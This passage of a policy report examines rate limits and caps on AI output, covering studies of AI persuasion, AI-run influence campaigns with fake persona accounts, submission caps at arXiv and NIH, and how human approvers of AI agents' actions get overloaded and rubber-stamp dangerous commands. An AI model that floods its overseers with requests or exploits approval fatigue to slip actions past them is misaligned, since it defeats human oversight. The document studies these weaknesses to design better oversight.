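The researchers also varied the instructions they gave the models. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values was less effective than either. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions.

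Responses with more claims also contained more false ones. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors probably didn't add to the persuasion, since another model told to make things up produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. A limit that reduced the number of claims might therefore reduce both persuasion and error, but it would also remove true information.

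### An AI held to a debater's pace

At least one experiment has slowed an AI persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI was still more persuasive. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI. They also made some of the AIs write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

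| | Words per reply | Wait for each reply | Checkable claims per conversation | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 294 | under 1 second | 37 | 13.9 |
| AI slowed down | 55 | 92 seconds | 12 | 9.7 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | about 5 | 9.7 |

The slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It kept about 70% of the full-speed AI's effect while writing less than a fifth as many words, perhaps because it made more claims per word. It made 12 claims in about 350 words, while the full-speed AI made 37 in about 1,900. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. But the number of claims can't fully explain the effect, because the debaters had the same effect as the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims.

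Because Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and delay together, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. Raw speed probably matters little within a single conversation. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 74 seconds for a 294-word reply, so a model that writes 10,000 words a minute has hardly any advantage over one that writes 300. A throughput cap would make little difference until it was below reading speed. The slowed AI produced 36 words a minute, a little slower than an adult types.

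Other experiments have varied length or delay separately, but they don't settle the question. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) capped the length of an AI's arguments and found that longer ones were more persuasive, but the audience was other AI models. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that slow replies made people trust a virtual agent less and want to use it less. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds in tasks such as writing a slogan. Neither delay study measured persuasion, so the effect of delay alone on how well an AI persuades people remains unknown.

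A delay could weaken persuasion by making people give up or by giving them time to think of objections. In the 2026 experiment, people did not give up when the AI was slowed, and exchanged about as many messages with it as with the fast one, although they were being paid to take part. There is also little sign that the fast AI succeeded by rushing people. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, but five to ten months later, the full-speed AI had kept about 14% of its effect, while the human persuaders had kept 5%. The AI's remaining effect was only 1.9 points by then, less than half of what slowing it down had initially removed.

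### Limiting words or claims

A cap on claims per minute would target what seems to make AI persuasive, but it would not be easy to enforce with a simple counter because someone would have to decide what counts as a claim. A cap on words is easier to enforce, but a chatbot can get around it by continuing the conversation.

The slowed AI made about two claims per reply, so it would need about 20 replies to make 37 claims. With a 92-second wait for each reply, that would take half an hour, and few people would stay that long without pay. The 20 replies would contain only about 1,100 words, fewer than the full-speed AI used to make the same number of claims. A length cap without the wait might therefore just make chatbots more concise, although the user would have to keep answering.

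The same cap would cut short a chatbot's explanation of a tax form or a medicine. It would also weaken persuasion that most people welcome. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

### Few openings for persuasion

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a political conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.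 Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been put to a vote, the hidden persuasion would have changed support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

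The researchers had chosen basic income, a topic related to jobs and money, but the chatbot had an opportunity to raise it in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. Even so, people in this group rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it.

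A rate limit would have made almost no difference here. Over eight weeks, users whose chatbot argued for basic income averaged three conversations that mentioned it, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged fewer than two. Even a cap of one such conversation a week would rarely have applied.

Mentioning basic income more often might not have made the chatbot more persuasive either. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot subtle and studied only one topic, so a company less worried about being caught might change opinions more. But it would have to argue more openly, which would make the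 campaign easier to detect.

These results are fairly strong evidence that speed is a minor part of AI persuasion. People read at their own pace, a slowed AI keeps most of its persuasive effect, and a chatbot that discusses politics only when users bring it up will often go weeks without doing so.

### What cheap volume adds

A propagandist can send people messages or publish articles without waiting for them to raise a subject. American political campaigns were already experimenting with AI text messages in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

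Before generative AI, election influence operations took a lot of labour. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes how Russia's Internet Research Agency used a team of 400 people to influence the 2016 American election. The operation reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. At its peak, the team published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, or about two each, so a cap of one post a day per account would hardly have affected it.

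Reaching people does not necessarily persuade them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite research that found 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the agency's Twitter campaign. The research detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

The best evidence of how AI changes a real propaganda campaign comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other websites, then it began using a language model to rewrite them with a political slant. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that its daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level and covered a wider range of topics. They showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. The newer articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, and readers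 found the site equally credible.

AI may not explain the whole increase, because the site's operators could have changed other things at the same time. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues cautiously used the site's busier months as the baseline.

A cap of ten articles a day would still have let DC Weekly publish its main product, a series of just over a dozen invented stories, within two days. The site published an average of about 94 articles a day between April and November 2023, but most were there to make it look like a real newspaper. The invented stories included one about the Ukrainian president buying luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. The operators also ran their own website, where no platform could impose a cap, and they quickly set up similar sites after journalists exposed it.

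Generating many drafts can also make each message more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had models write at least 12 versions of every reply and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. For open-weight models, this added 2.3 points to the effect, while tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4. A rate limit would count the unused drafts only if it covered the model's total output rather than the messages sent. Even then, a propagandist could avoid the limit by running a small open-weight model on private hardware, and the method made one such model at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

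Sending more messages to the same person may bring diminishing returns. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that AI became less persuasive over successive questions, while paid human persuaders did not. An operator may therefore gain more by messaging new people than by sending more messages to the same ones.

### Thousands of AI personas under a cap

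Schroeder and colleagues warn of AI swarms, groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, coordinate and adapt to people's reactions. One operator could run thousands of these accounts and give each its own style and posting rhythm, which would make them harder to detect than bots that post the same text at the same time.

This is partly a forecast, because the full capabilities are still emerging, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks in Africa. But some of the techniques are already in use. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nine influence operations that had tried to use its Claude models, according to WDBO, an American radio station. The groups behind them had created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's to promote the same political view.

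Suppose a platform lets each account message 20 new people a day, and an operator runs a campaign for 30 days without contacting anyone twice. If 2% of those people have a full 14-minute conversation, the median length in the 2026 experiments, the campaign grows as follows.

| Accounts | People messaged | Full conversations | Hours of work if people did the persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 12 | 2.8 |
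| 100 | 60,000 | 1,200 | 280 |
| 1,000 | 600,000 | 12,000 | 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 6,000,000 | 120,000 | 28,000 |

Human persuaders for the largest campaign would cost £336,000 at £12 an hour. Language models could hold the same conversations for a small fraction of that. Cost matters because generative AI lets many more firms offer influence campaigns, as C. Shawn Eib of the disinformation-detection company Alethea told Axios in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

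Slowing every reply wouldn't reduce the number of conversations, because separate copies of the model can hold them all at once. If slower replies made each conversation 30% less persuasive, as in the 2026 experiment, an operator with 1,000 accounts could make up the loss by running about 1,430. Halving the cap to ten people a day would be more effective, since the operator would need 2,000 accounts to reach as many people. As with spam, the effect of either limit depends on how much each extra account costs.

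Coordination also lets accounts reach more people under the same cap. If 1,000 accounts sent a total of 600,000 messages to people picked at random from a population of a million, some people would get several messages and others none. With *m* messages and *P* people, the expected number reached is about *P*(1 − *e*^(−*m*/*P*)), or 451,000 in this case. If the accounts shared a list of whom they had contacted, they would reach 600,000 people.

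A swarm may also target the same person repeatedly to make a view seem popular. If 50 personas each leave one supportive comment under a news article, every account stays far below its cap. A platform could limit the total number of comments on the article, but that would also silence real readers. Schroeder and colleagues instead recommend looking for signs of coordination and making fake identities harder or more expensive to use, for instance through stronger verification or small subscription fees. They acknowledge that real grassroots movements can also produce bursts of similar posts, and that identity checks could endanger dissidents who need anonymity.

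### Reminders to take a break

Some governments have tried to interrupt long conversations with companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing friendship or romance. These rules mainly address emotional dependence, but they could also give users a chance to step back from a persuasive conversation.

By mid-2026 at least 11 American states required companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they were talking to an AI, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Most required a reminder every three hours, either for everyone or only for minors, while Connecticut and Washington required hourly reminders for minors. California's reminder must also suggest a break, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Tech Policy Press' *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* describes a Chinese rule that requires a pop-up after two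 hours of continuous use. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025).

These reminders don't limit output, because the user can dismiss them and carry on. They also come too late to interrupt most persuasion. Someone could have twelve 14-minute conversations in a row before the first three-hour reminder appeared.

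There is little evidence that reminders help. Researchers interviewed by MSUToday (2026) cautioned that repeatedly telling people a chatbot isn't human lacks strong scientific support. In *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026), a small study of other kinds of breaks, nine of the 16 participants ranked a simple break reminder as their least preferred option for long-term use, and some found it easy to ignore.

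The laws may also be wrong to base reminders on session length. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that those who felt dependent on AI used chatbots more often but did not have significantly longer sessions. Frequent users with short sessions would rarely see a reminder. The study can't show whether frequent use causes dependence or the other way round.

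A daily quota would affect people who make many short visits more than a reminder based on continuous use would. Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, limited users under 18 to two hours a day while it phased out their access, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). A teenager who opened the app 30 times a day for five minutes each time would never trigger a reminder set for two hours of continuous use, but would reach the daily limit after the 24th visit.

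## Submission caps where human reviewers are overloaded

Daily limits on companion chatbots are meant to protect their users, but quotas can also protect people who review submissions, such as patent examiners or the volunteers who screen scientific papers. AI makes it much faster to write a paper or a patent application, but a person usually still has to check it. Since 2025, several institutions have responded by limiting how much each person may submit.

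### More papers, patent applications and bug reports

arXiv is the largest archive of preprints, papers that scientists post online, usually before a journal has reviewed them. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The later batch led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of a new cap. That is more than one ticket for every five papers.

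*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on overloaded reviewers, reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI drafting tools, though one month's figure doesn't show whether it lasted.

A small project can have the same problem with far fewer submissions. Volunteers maintain much of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was getting about two security reports a week. About a fifth of that year's reports were AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours, so two reports could take 3 to 24 hours of their combined time. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for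 reports, which removed much of the reason to send bad ones without limiting how many good ones anyone could send.

Some reviewers also use AI. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. Another study found that about one in twenty papers accepted by two leading computer science conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. Reviewers may never have checked references very carefully, but invented ones used to be rare.

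### How much of the increase AI caused

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2026) tracked 168,553 authors from January 2022 to July 2024. After authors adopted language models, their output rose relative to that of authors who hadn't, by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (mainly social science). The largest gain, 89.3%, was on bioRxiv among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably save a lot of time on writing in English.

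*Scientific production in the era of large language models* assumes an author began using a model in the month when a detector first flagged one of their abstracts, because the actual start date couldn't be observed. In their 2026 comment on the paper, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet show that this method finds a gain even if AI has no effect.

Suppose an author writes one paper in half of the months and four in the other half, and the detector flags 10% of papers at random. A four-paper month has a 34% chance of containing a flagged paper, against 10% for a one-paper month. The months before the first flag are therefore mostly one-paper months and average about 2.3 papers, while later months average 2.5, so the author appears to have become 10% more productive. Renault and colleagues found the same pattern in real arXiv records when they flagged papers at random, and again when they used only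 data from before ChatGPT.

For *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, the physicist Contaldi (2026) counted papers instead of using AI-text detectors. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to 2025, close to arXiv's historical rate, so chatbots had little visible effect on the total. Submissions jumped in early 2026, a few months after companies released models that could work on their own for long periods. Mathematics papers not also listed under computer science rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Experimental particle physics, which depends on machines and large teams, had no such jump.

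AI agents are the most likely cause, given the timing and the differences between fields, although Contaldi's counts can't show which papers agents helped to write or whether those papers are any good. For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent retrieved the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours. Contaldi estimates that this work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

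### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Before the limit, moderators used their own judgment about when to slow down a prolific submitter. Rejected papers count towards the two, but papers that a co-author submits do not, as theHigherGeometer (2026) points out in a social media post. A separate limit of three papers in process at once dates from 2024.

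Submissions to arXiv still rose, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. Nobody knows how many papers arXiv would have received without the cap.

The cap may have made so little difference to the total because most of the growth, at least in mathematics, came from an increase in the number of authors. By Contaldi's figures, mathematics had 13,536 distinct authors, up from 8,267 a year earlier, and that increase accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in papers. If each of those authors submitted the two papers a month that the cap allows, arXiv would receive 27,072 in mathematics alone, more than three times the September total. At most 23.5% of September's mathematics papers could have been over the limit,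 because only that share had an author who appeared on three or more. The true share is probably much smaller, since a prolific author can still submit two papers and leave others to co-authors.

telescoper (2026), a blogger on astronomy, expects large collaborations to get around the limit in this way. Ten people who always work together can submit 20 papers a month. People who work alone can't take turns, and they wrote 37% of the mathematics papers in September 2026, up from 29% a year earlier.

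Total submissions may be the wrong measure of the cap's success, however. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, is quoted in 404 Media (Gault, 2026) as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks. If that is right, the cap could save moderators a lot of work even while the total rises. arXiv could settle this by publishing how long papers wait, or how many hours moderators work, before and after October.

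### Grant applications and a theory conference

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, adopted a looser cap after one researcher submitted more than 40 applications in a single review round (Almeida, 2026, *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year*). Since 25 September 2025, each lead researcher may submit up to six applications a year. Renewals and resubmissions count toward the limit, but training and conference grants are exempt (Indiana University, 2025).

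The cap affects about 1.3% of applicants, according to Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications*. Suppose, for illustration, that 13 of every 1,000 applicants would send ten applications each and the rest would average 1.5. The cap would then remove 52 of about 1,610 applications, or 3%. It prevents another case like the researcher who submitted 40, but if AI led everyone else to send three applications instead of one or two, reviewers would have nearly twice as much work without anyone breaking the rule.

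NIH does not seem to have published figures on how the cap affected reviewers' workload. The same policy also barred applications "substantially developed" by AI, so even a clear fall in applications would be hard to attribute to the cap.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for 2027. The program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are now public and carry their authors' names, and each one needs a video of an author explaining the work. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, but the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026.

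A limit of five papers per author still allows many submissions. If the papers had three authors on average, 1,000 people could have written all of them without anyone exceeding the limit. The video requirement instead adds some work for every paper, much as a charge per message adds a cost to every message. It evidently didn't keep the number of submissions down either, though it may have deterred some authors who couldn't explain their results.

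### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

Naito describes the reviewers' problem with an inequality. Careful review is possible only while

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of submissions in a period, *L* is the reviewing time each one needs and *C* is review capacity. Five reviewers with 40 hours a week each can handle 100 applications that take two hours. If 120 arrive, the reviewers must leave some unread or spend only 100 minutes on each. The inequality applies to good submissions too, and these may take longer, because a reviewer can't reject them at a glance.

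The best evidence Naito cites comes from American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman found in 2017 that promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were less valid on average.

If the number of submissions grows by 20% a year and each takes 8% longer to review, the total work grows by about 30% a year, because 1.20 × 1.08 is roughly 1.30. Work that starts at *W* and grows at rate *g* reaches *W*(1 + *g*)^*t* after *t* years. With a fixed capacity *C*, reviewers become overloaded after

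*t* = ln(*C*/*W*) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

Doubling *C* adds ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) to this, or 2.6 years if *g* is 30%. At that growth rate, even a permanent 95% cut in the work would add only 11.4 years. The table shows how long an office has if it starts with spare capacity.

| Annual growth in work | Years until overload, capacity twice the work | Years until overload, capacity four times the work |
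|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 28.4 |
| 0% | never | never |

Naito concludes that institutions should try to slow the growth in submissions, because hiring only postpones the problem. This is convincing if they can slow it a lot. For an office with twice the capacity it needs, cutting annual growth from 30% to 5% delays overload by more than eleven years. Cutting it to 15% delays overload by only a little over two years, slightly less than doubling the staff would. An office whose reviewers are already fully occupied gains nothing from slower growth until it also hires people or reduces the existing work, and arXiv seems to be in roughly this position.

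Hiring could keep up only if capacity also grew by 30% a year. AI tools for reviewers might increase capacity that fast. Naito objects that where a person is responsible for the decision, someone has to check the AI's verdict, which also takes time. This objection is good for patents and court filings but weak where a computer can verify the result, such as a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Naito leaves such cases out of the model.

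### A score, a cap and a wait

Naito proposes a scheme called Flow-by-Flow that limits reviewers' work without anyone judging whether a submission is good. It begins with a score that estimates the work from things a computer can count, such as pages, references and a patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what the patent protects. The office divides each count by the median for past submissions in the same field, replaces any result below one with one, and multiplies the results together. (It can also give some counts more weight than others.)

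Suppose the median application has 30 pages, 15 claims and 20 references. An application with 60 pages, 30 claims and 10 references scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. Because of the minimum of one, the short reference list doesn't offset the extra pages and claims.

Reviewers also work under a fixed cap, such as 100 hours a week in total, and carry unfinished work over to the next week. The cap protects them even if the score is badly wrong, but applicants' submissions still pile up if more than 100 hours of work arrive each week. The office therefore also has to limit what enters the queue.

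Each person gets an allowance of ordinary submissions. Anyone who exceeds it, or whose score is above a threshold, has to wait in person at an office that checks identity documents at the start and the end. If the threshold is 2 and the basic wait is two hours, the application that scored 4 requires a four-hour wait. Each submission needs its own wait, so someone who generated 100,000 drafts would have to wait at least 200,000 hours to submit them all, about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year.

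The wait resembles the computational puzzles for email, but a spammer who can hijack a million computers can't make a million people wait. Naito prefers waiting to a fee because people differ far more in how much money they have than in how many hours. Rich applicants can still hire others to wait for them. At $30 an hour, a four-hour wait costs $120, which would stop speculative filings worth $50 each. To stop an application worth $10,000, the wait would have to exceed 333 hours.

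Naito doesn't recommend the wait, which would be hard on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office. The example is meant to show that a scheme can slow heavy users without judging content or using reviewers' time. Naito suggests that journals and private platforms begin with a limit per person, the score and the cap on hours.

### Three more years, if the assumptions hold

Naito simulated the scheme 100,000 times, drawing the growth rates and other quantities at random from assumed ranges. With more reviewers but no limit on submissions, reviewers became overloaded after a median of five years. With the limit per person and the score as well, the median was eight years, and the median gain was three years.

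| Assumptions | Runs in which the full scheme outlasted extra reviewers alone | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Main ranges | 91% | 3 years |
| Limit on submissions, no score | 16% | −1 year |
| Score at first halves the work, but has no effect after 5 years | 20% | 0 years |
| Number of submissions grows by 50% to 100% a year | 100% | 5 years |
| Time per submission doesn't grow | 94.5% | at least 16 years |

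The limit without the score does badly partly because Naito assumes that running the limit takes money away from hiring reviewers. If it takes none, the limit never does worse than hiring extra reviewers alone.

Nobody has tried the score, so its assumed effect is a guess. In the main runs, the score initially removes 50% to 95% of the work and takes 5 to 50 years to lose its effect. Naito acknowledges that applicants with AI might learn to beat it within a year or two. If the effect disappears within about six years, the scheme loses its advantage in most runs. The growth in reviewing time per item is also a guess, although there is a hint from arXiv that it may be real. CERN Courier reported in 2026 that the number of papers arXiv held back for closer checking was rising even faster than its rejection rate.

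The assumption that a limit per person keeps the total from more than doubling is reasonable only if the number of submitters is stable. In mathematics, the total doubled within a year, and most of the increase came from additional authors. A cap on reviewers' total hours avoids this problem, but the institution must then turn work away or let it wait. In the median run, reviewers could not handle half of the work submitted in the tenth year, even with the full scheme. With extra reviewers alone, they could not handle 82% of it.

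### Longer documents instead of more documents

When a cap limits how many documents people can submit, they can make each one longer. In the example of the five reviewers, suppose a cap reduces applications from 100 to 80 a week. Applicants respond by putting more into each, so reviewing one takes 2.6 hours instead of two. The reviewers now need 208 hours a week instead of 200.

Patent offices have dealt with this for years because they charge for some features of an application and not others. The European Patent Office charges for each claim beyond the 15th and each page beyond the 35th. Charging for claims makes sense, since a study of more than 200,000 European applications found that those with more claims took longer to examine. After the office changed its claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept equally broad protection, according to research that Naito cites. Some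 patent lawyers advise clients to combine several versions of an invention in one claim to avoid such fees.

Patent descriptions have been growing longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but hardly for length. More complicated technology could explain part of this. Still, the fees clearly changed how applicants wrote, and examiners' work probably fell by less than the number of claims did.

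The United States went further in 2007, with a rule that would have required additional justification from applicants who filed more than 25 claims, or more than five independent claims (those that don't build on another claim). Opponents sued, a court blocked the rule before it took effect, and the patent office rescinded it in 2009, so it left no data on how applicants would have responded to a firm limit.

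Naito's score counts several features to make this kind of substitution harder. An applicant who shortens the text may have to add claims or leave something out. But language models are good at rewriting a document to fit several limits at once, and a dense 15-page application can take longer to understand than a clear 30-page one.

At arXiv, longer papers could be an improvement. Gault reports that moderators were seeing more thin papers and more "salami" papers, in which researchers spread one study over several articles. If the cap leads an author to combine three of these articles into one, moderators have one submission to process and readers get the whole study in one place.

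### Prolific authors and borrowed names

Caps also affect people who write a lot of good papers. In September 2025, before the surge in mathematics, 7.8% of papers in the field had an author who appeared on three or more that month. Under arXiv's rule, such an author can usually ask a co-author to submit the third paper, or wait until the next month. The delay matters more when two groups are racing to publish the same result. A mistaken rejection also uses up half of the month's allowance.

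The NIH cap is harder on an honest applicant who reaches it, since the wait can last most of a year. Someone limited to six applications might drop an unusual idea and keep the safer ones. Naito notes that a per-person limit on court filings would be hard to justify at all, because access to a court is a right. American courts instead limit the length of some documents, and California requires people with a record of abusive lawsuits to get a judge's permission before filing another without a lawyer. The judge has to consider the merits of the case before giving permission, which takes time.

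An institution could lessen the harm by raising the cap for people with a good record, as is done with email accounts. It could also record the filing date immediately and delay only the review. Naito recommends this for patents, where an earlier date can decide who owns an invention.

All these caps depend on knowing who is submitting. Patent offices and grant agencies generally know this, but most journals check identity only loosely. A project like curl would lose useful reports if it refused anonymous submissions. Since January 2026 arXiv has required newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Previously an email address at a university or research institute was enough. The change was a response to fraudulent papers, but it also makes extra accounts harder to get.

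Identity checks do little to stop people from lending their names to others' papers. In CERN Courier, arXiv's Sigurðsson calls it major misconduct to add an author without that person's knowledge, but a colleague may agree to be listed. If a professor puts a doctoral student's name on two extra papers a month and the student submits them, both are real people with valid accounts, and arXiv has no simple way to tell whether the student did any of the work.

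## Slowing AI agents to the pace of human oversight

arXiv can't control the AI tools its authors use, but a company that runs its own agents can decide how fast they work. If its staff can check 20 actions an hour, it can stop the agents from proposing more. It is harder to find out how much people can really check, because overloaded reviewers tend to keep up by looking less closely.

### Why queues grow before reviewers run out of time

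Naito's condition, *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, only requires reviewers to have enough time in total. A team can meet it and still take hours to answer, because requests don't arrive evenly.

Suppose one reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour and agents send 18 an hour at random moments. The reviewer is sometimes idle, but at other times five requests arrive within a few minutes and most of them have to wait. In the simplest model of such a queue, a request spends an average of

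1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours

waiting and under review, where *μ* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour and *λ* is the number that arrive. With 18 arrivals an hour, this comes to half an hour. With 19.8, it comes to five hours, although the reviewer has only 10% more work.

Long waits matter most when a decision has a deadline. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for building legal and company rules into agents' software. In one example, the software holds a purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes and rejects it if nobody has decided by then. In the simple model, the share of requests that take longer than ten minutes is *e*^(−(*μ* − *λ*)/6), assuming late requests stay in the queue.

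| Requests per hour | Time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3.3 minutes | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 72% |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 hours | 97% |
| 20 or more | 100% | grows without limit | nearly all |

A company that wanted 95% of decisions within ten minutes could send this reviewer only about two requests an hour, a tenth of what the reviewer can handle.

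The model assumes that requests arrive independently and that review times vary widely around an average of three minutes. Each figure is a long-run average, and at 19.8 requests an hour, a queue that starts empty would take hundreds of working hours to reach that average. Requests would not wait at all if arrivals and reviews were perfectly regular, and they would wait longer if many agents started work at the same time and sent bursts of requests.

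When agents send requests almost as fast as the reviewer can handle them, slowing the agents by 9%, from 19.8 requests an hour to 18, cuts the average time a request takes from five hours to half an hour. A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut it to about four minutes. A sensible cap is therefore well below the most that reviewers can handle.

The least realistic assumption is that the reviewer never hurries.

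### Approving requests without reading them

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests; a later figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests.

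Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

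The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, the decline is some evidence for limiting how many requests each person sees. Such a limit probably wouldn't achieve much alone, though, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

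Part of the problem is that approval requests can be unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files. In 31 of them, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show the file's code. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

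People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills needed to oversee them. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of automation and AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so the size of the effect on people who supervise agents is uncertain.

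Fewer manual approvals don't always mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users use automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often.

### More code than reviewers can read

Programmers usually submit changes to shared software as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before the changes become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief told developers in June 2025 to use AI to double their pull requests. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

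Reviewers approved most of their extra pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful work, and anything beyond it got a quick approval or went to an AI reviewer.

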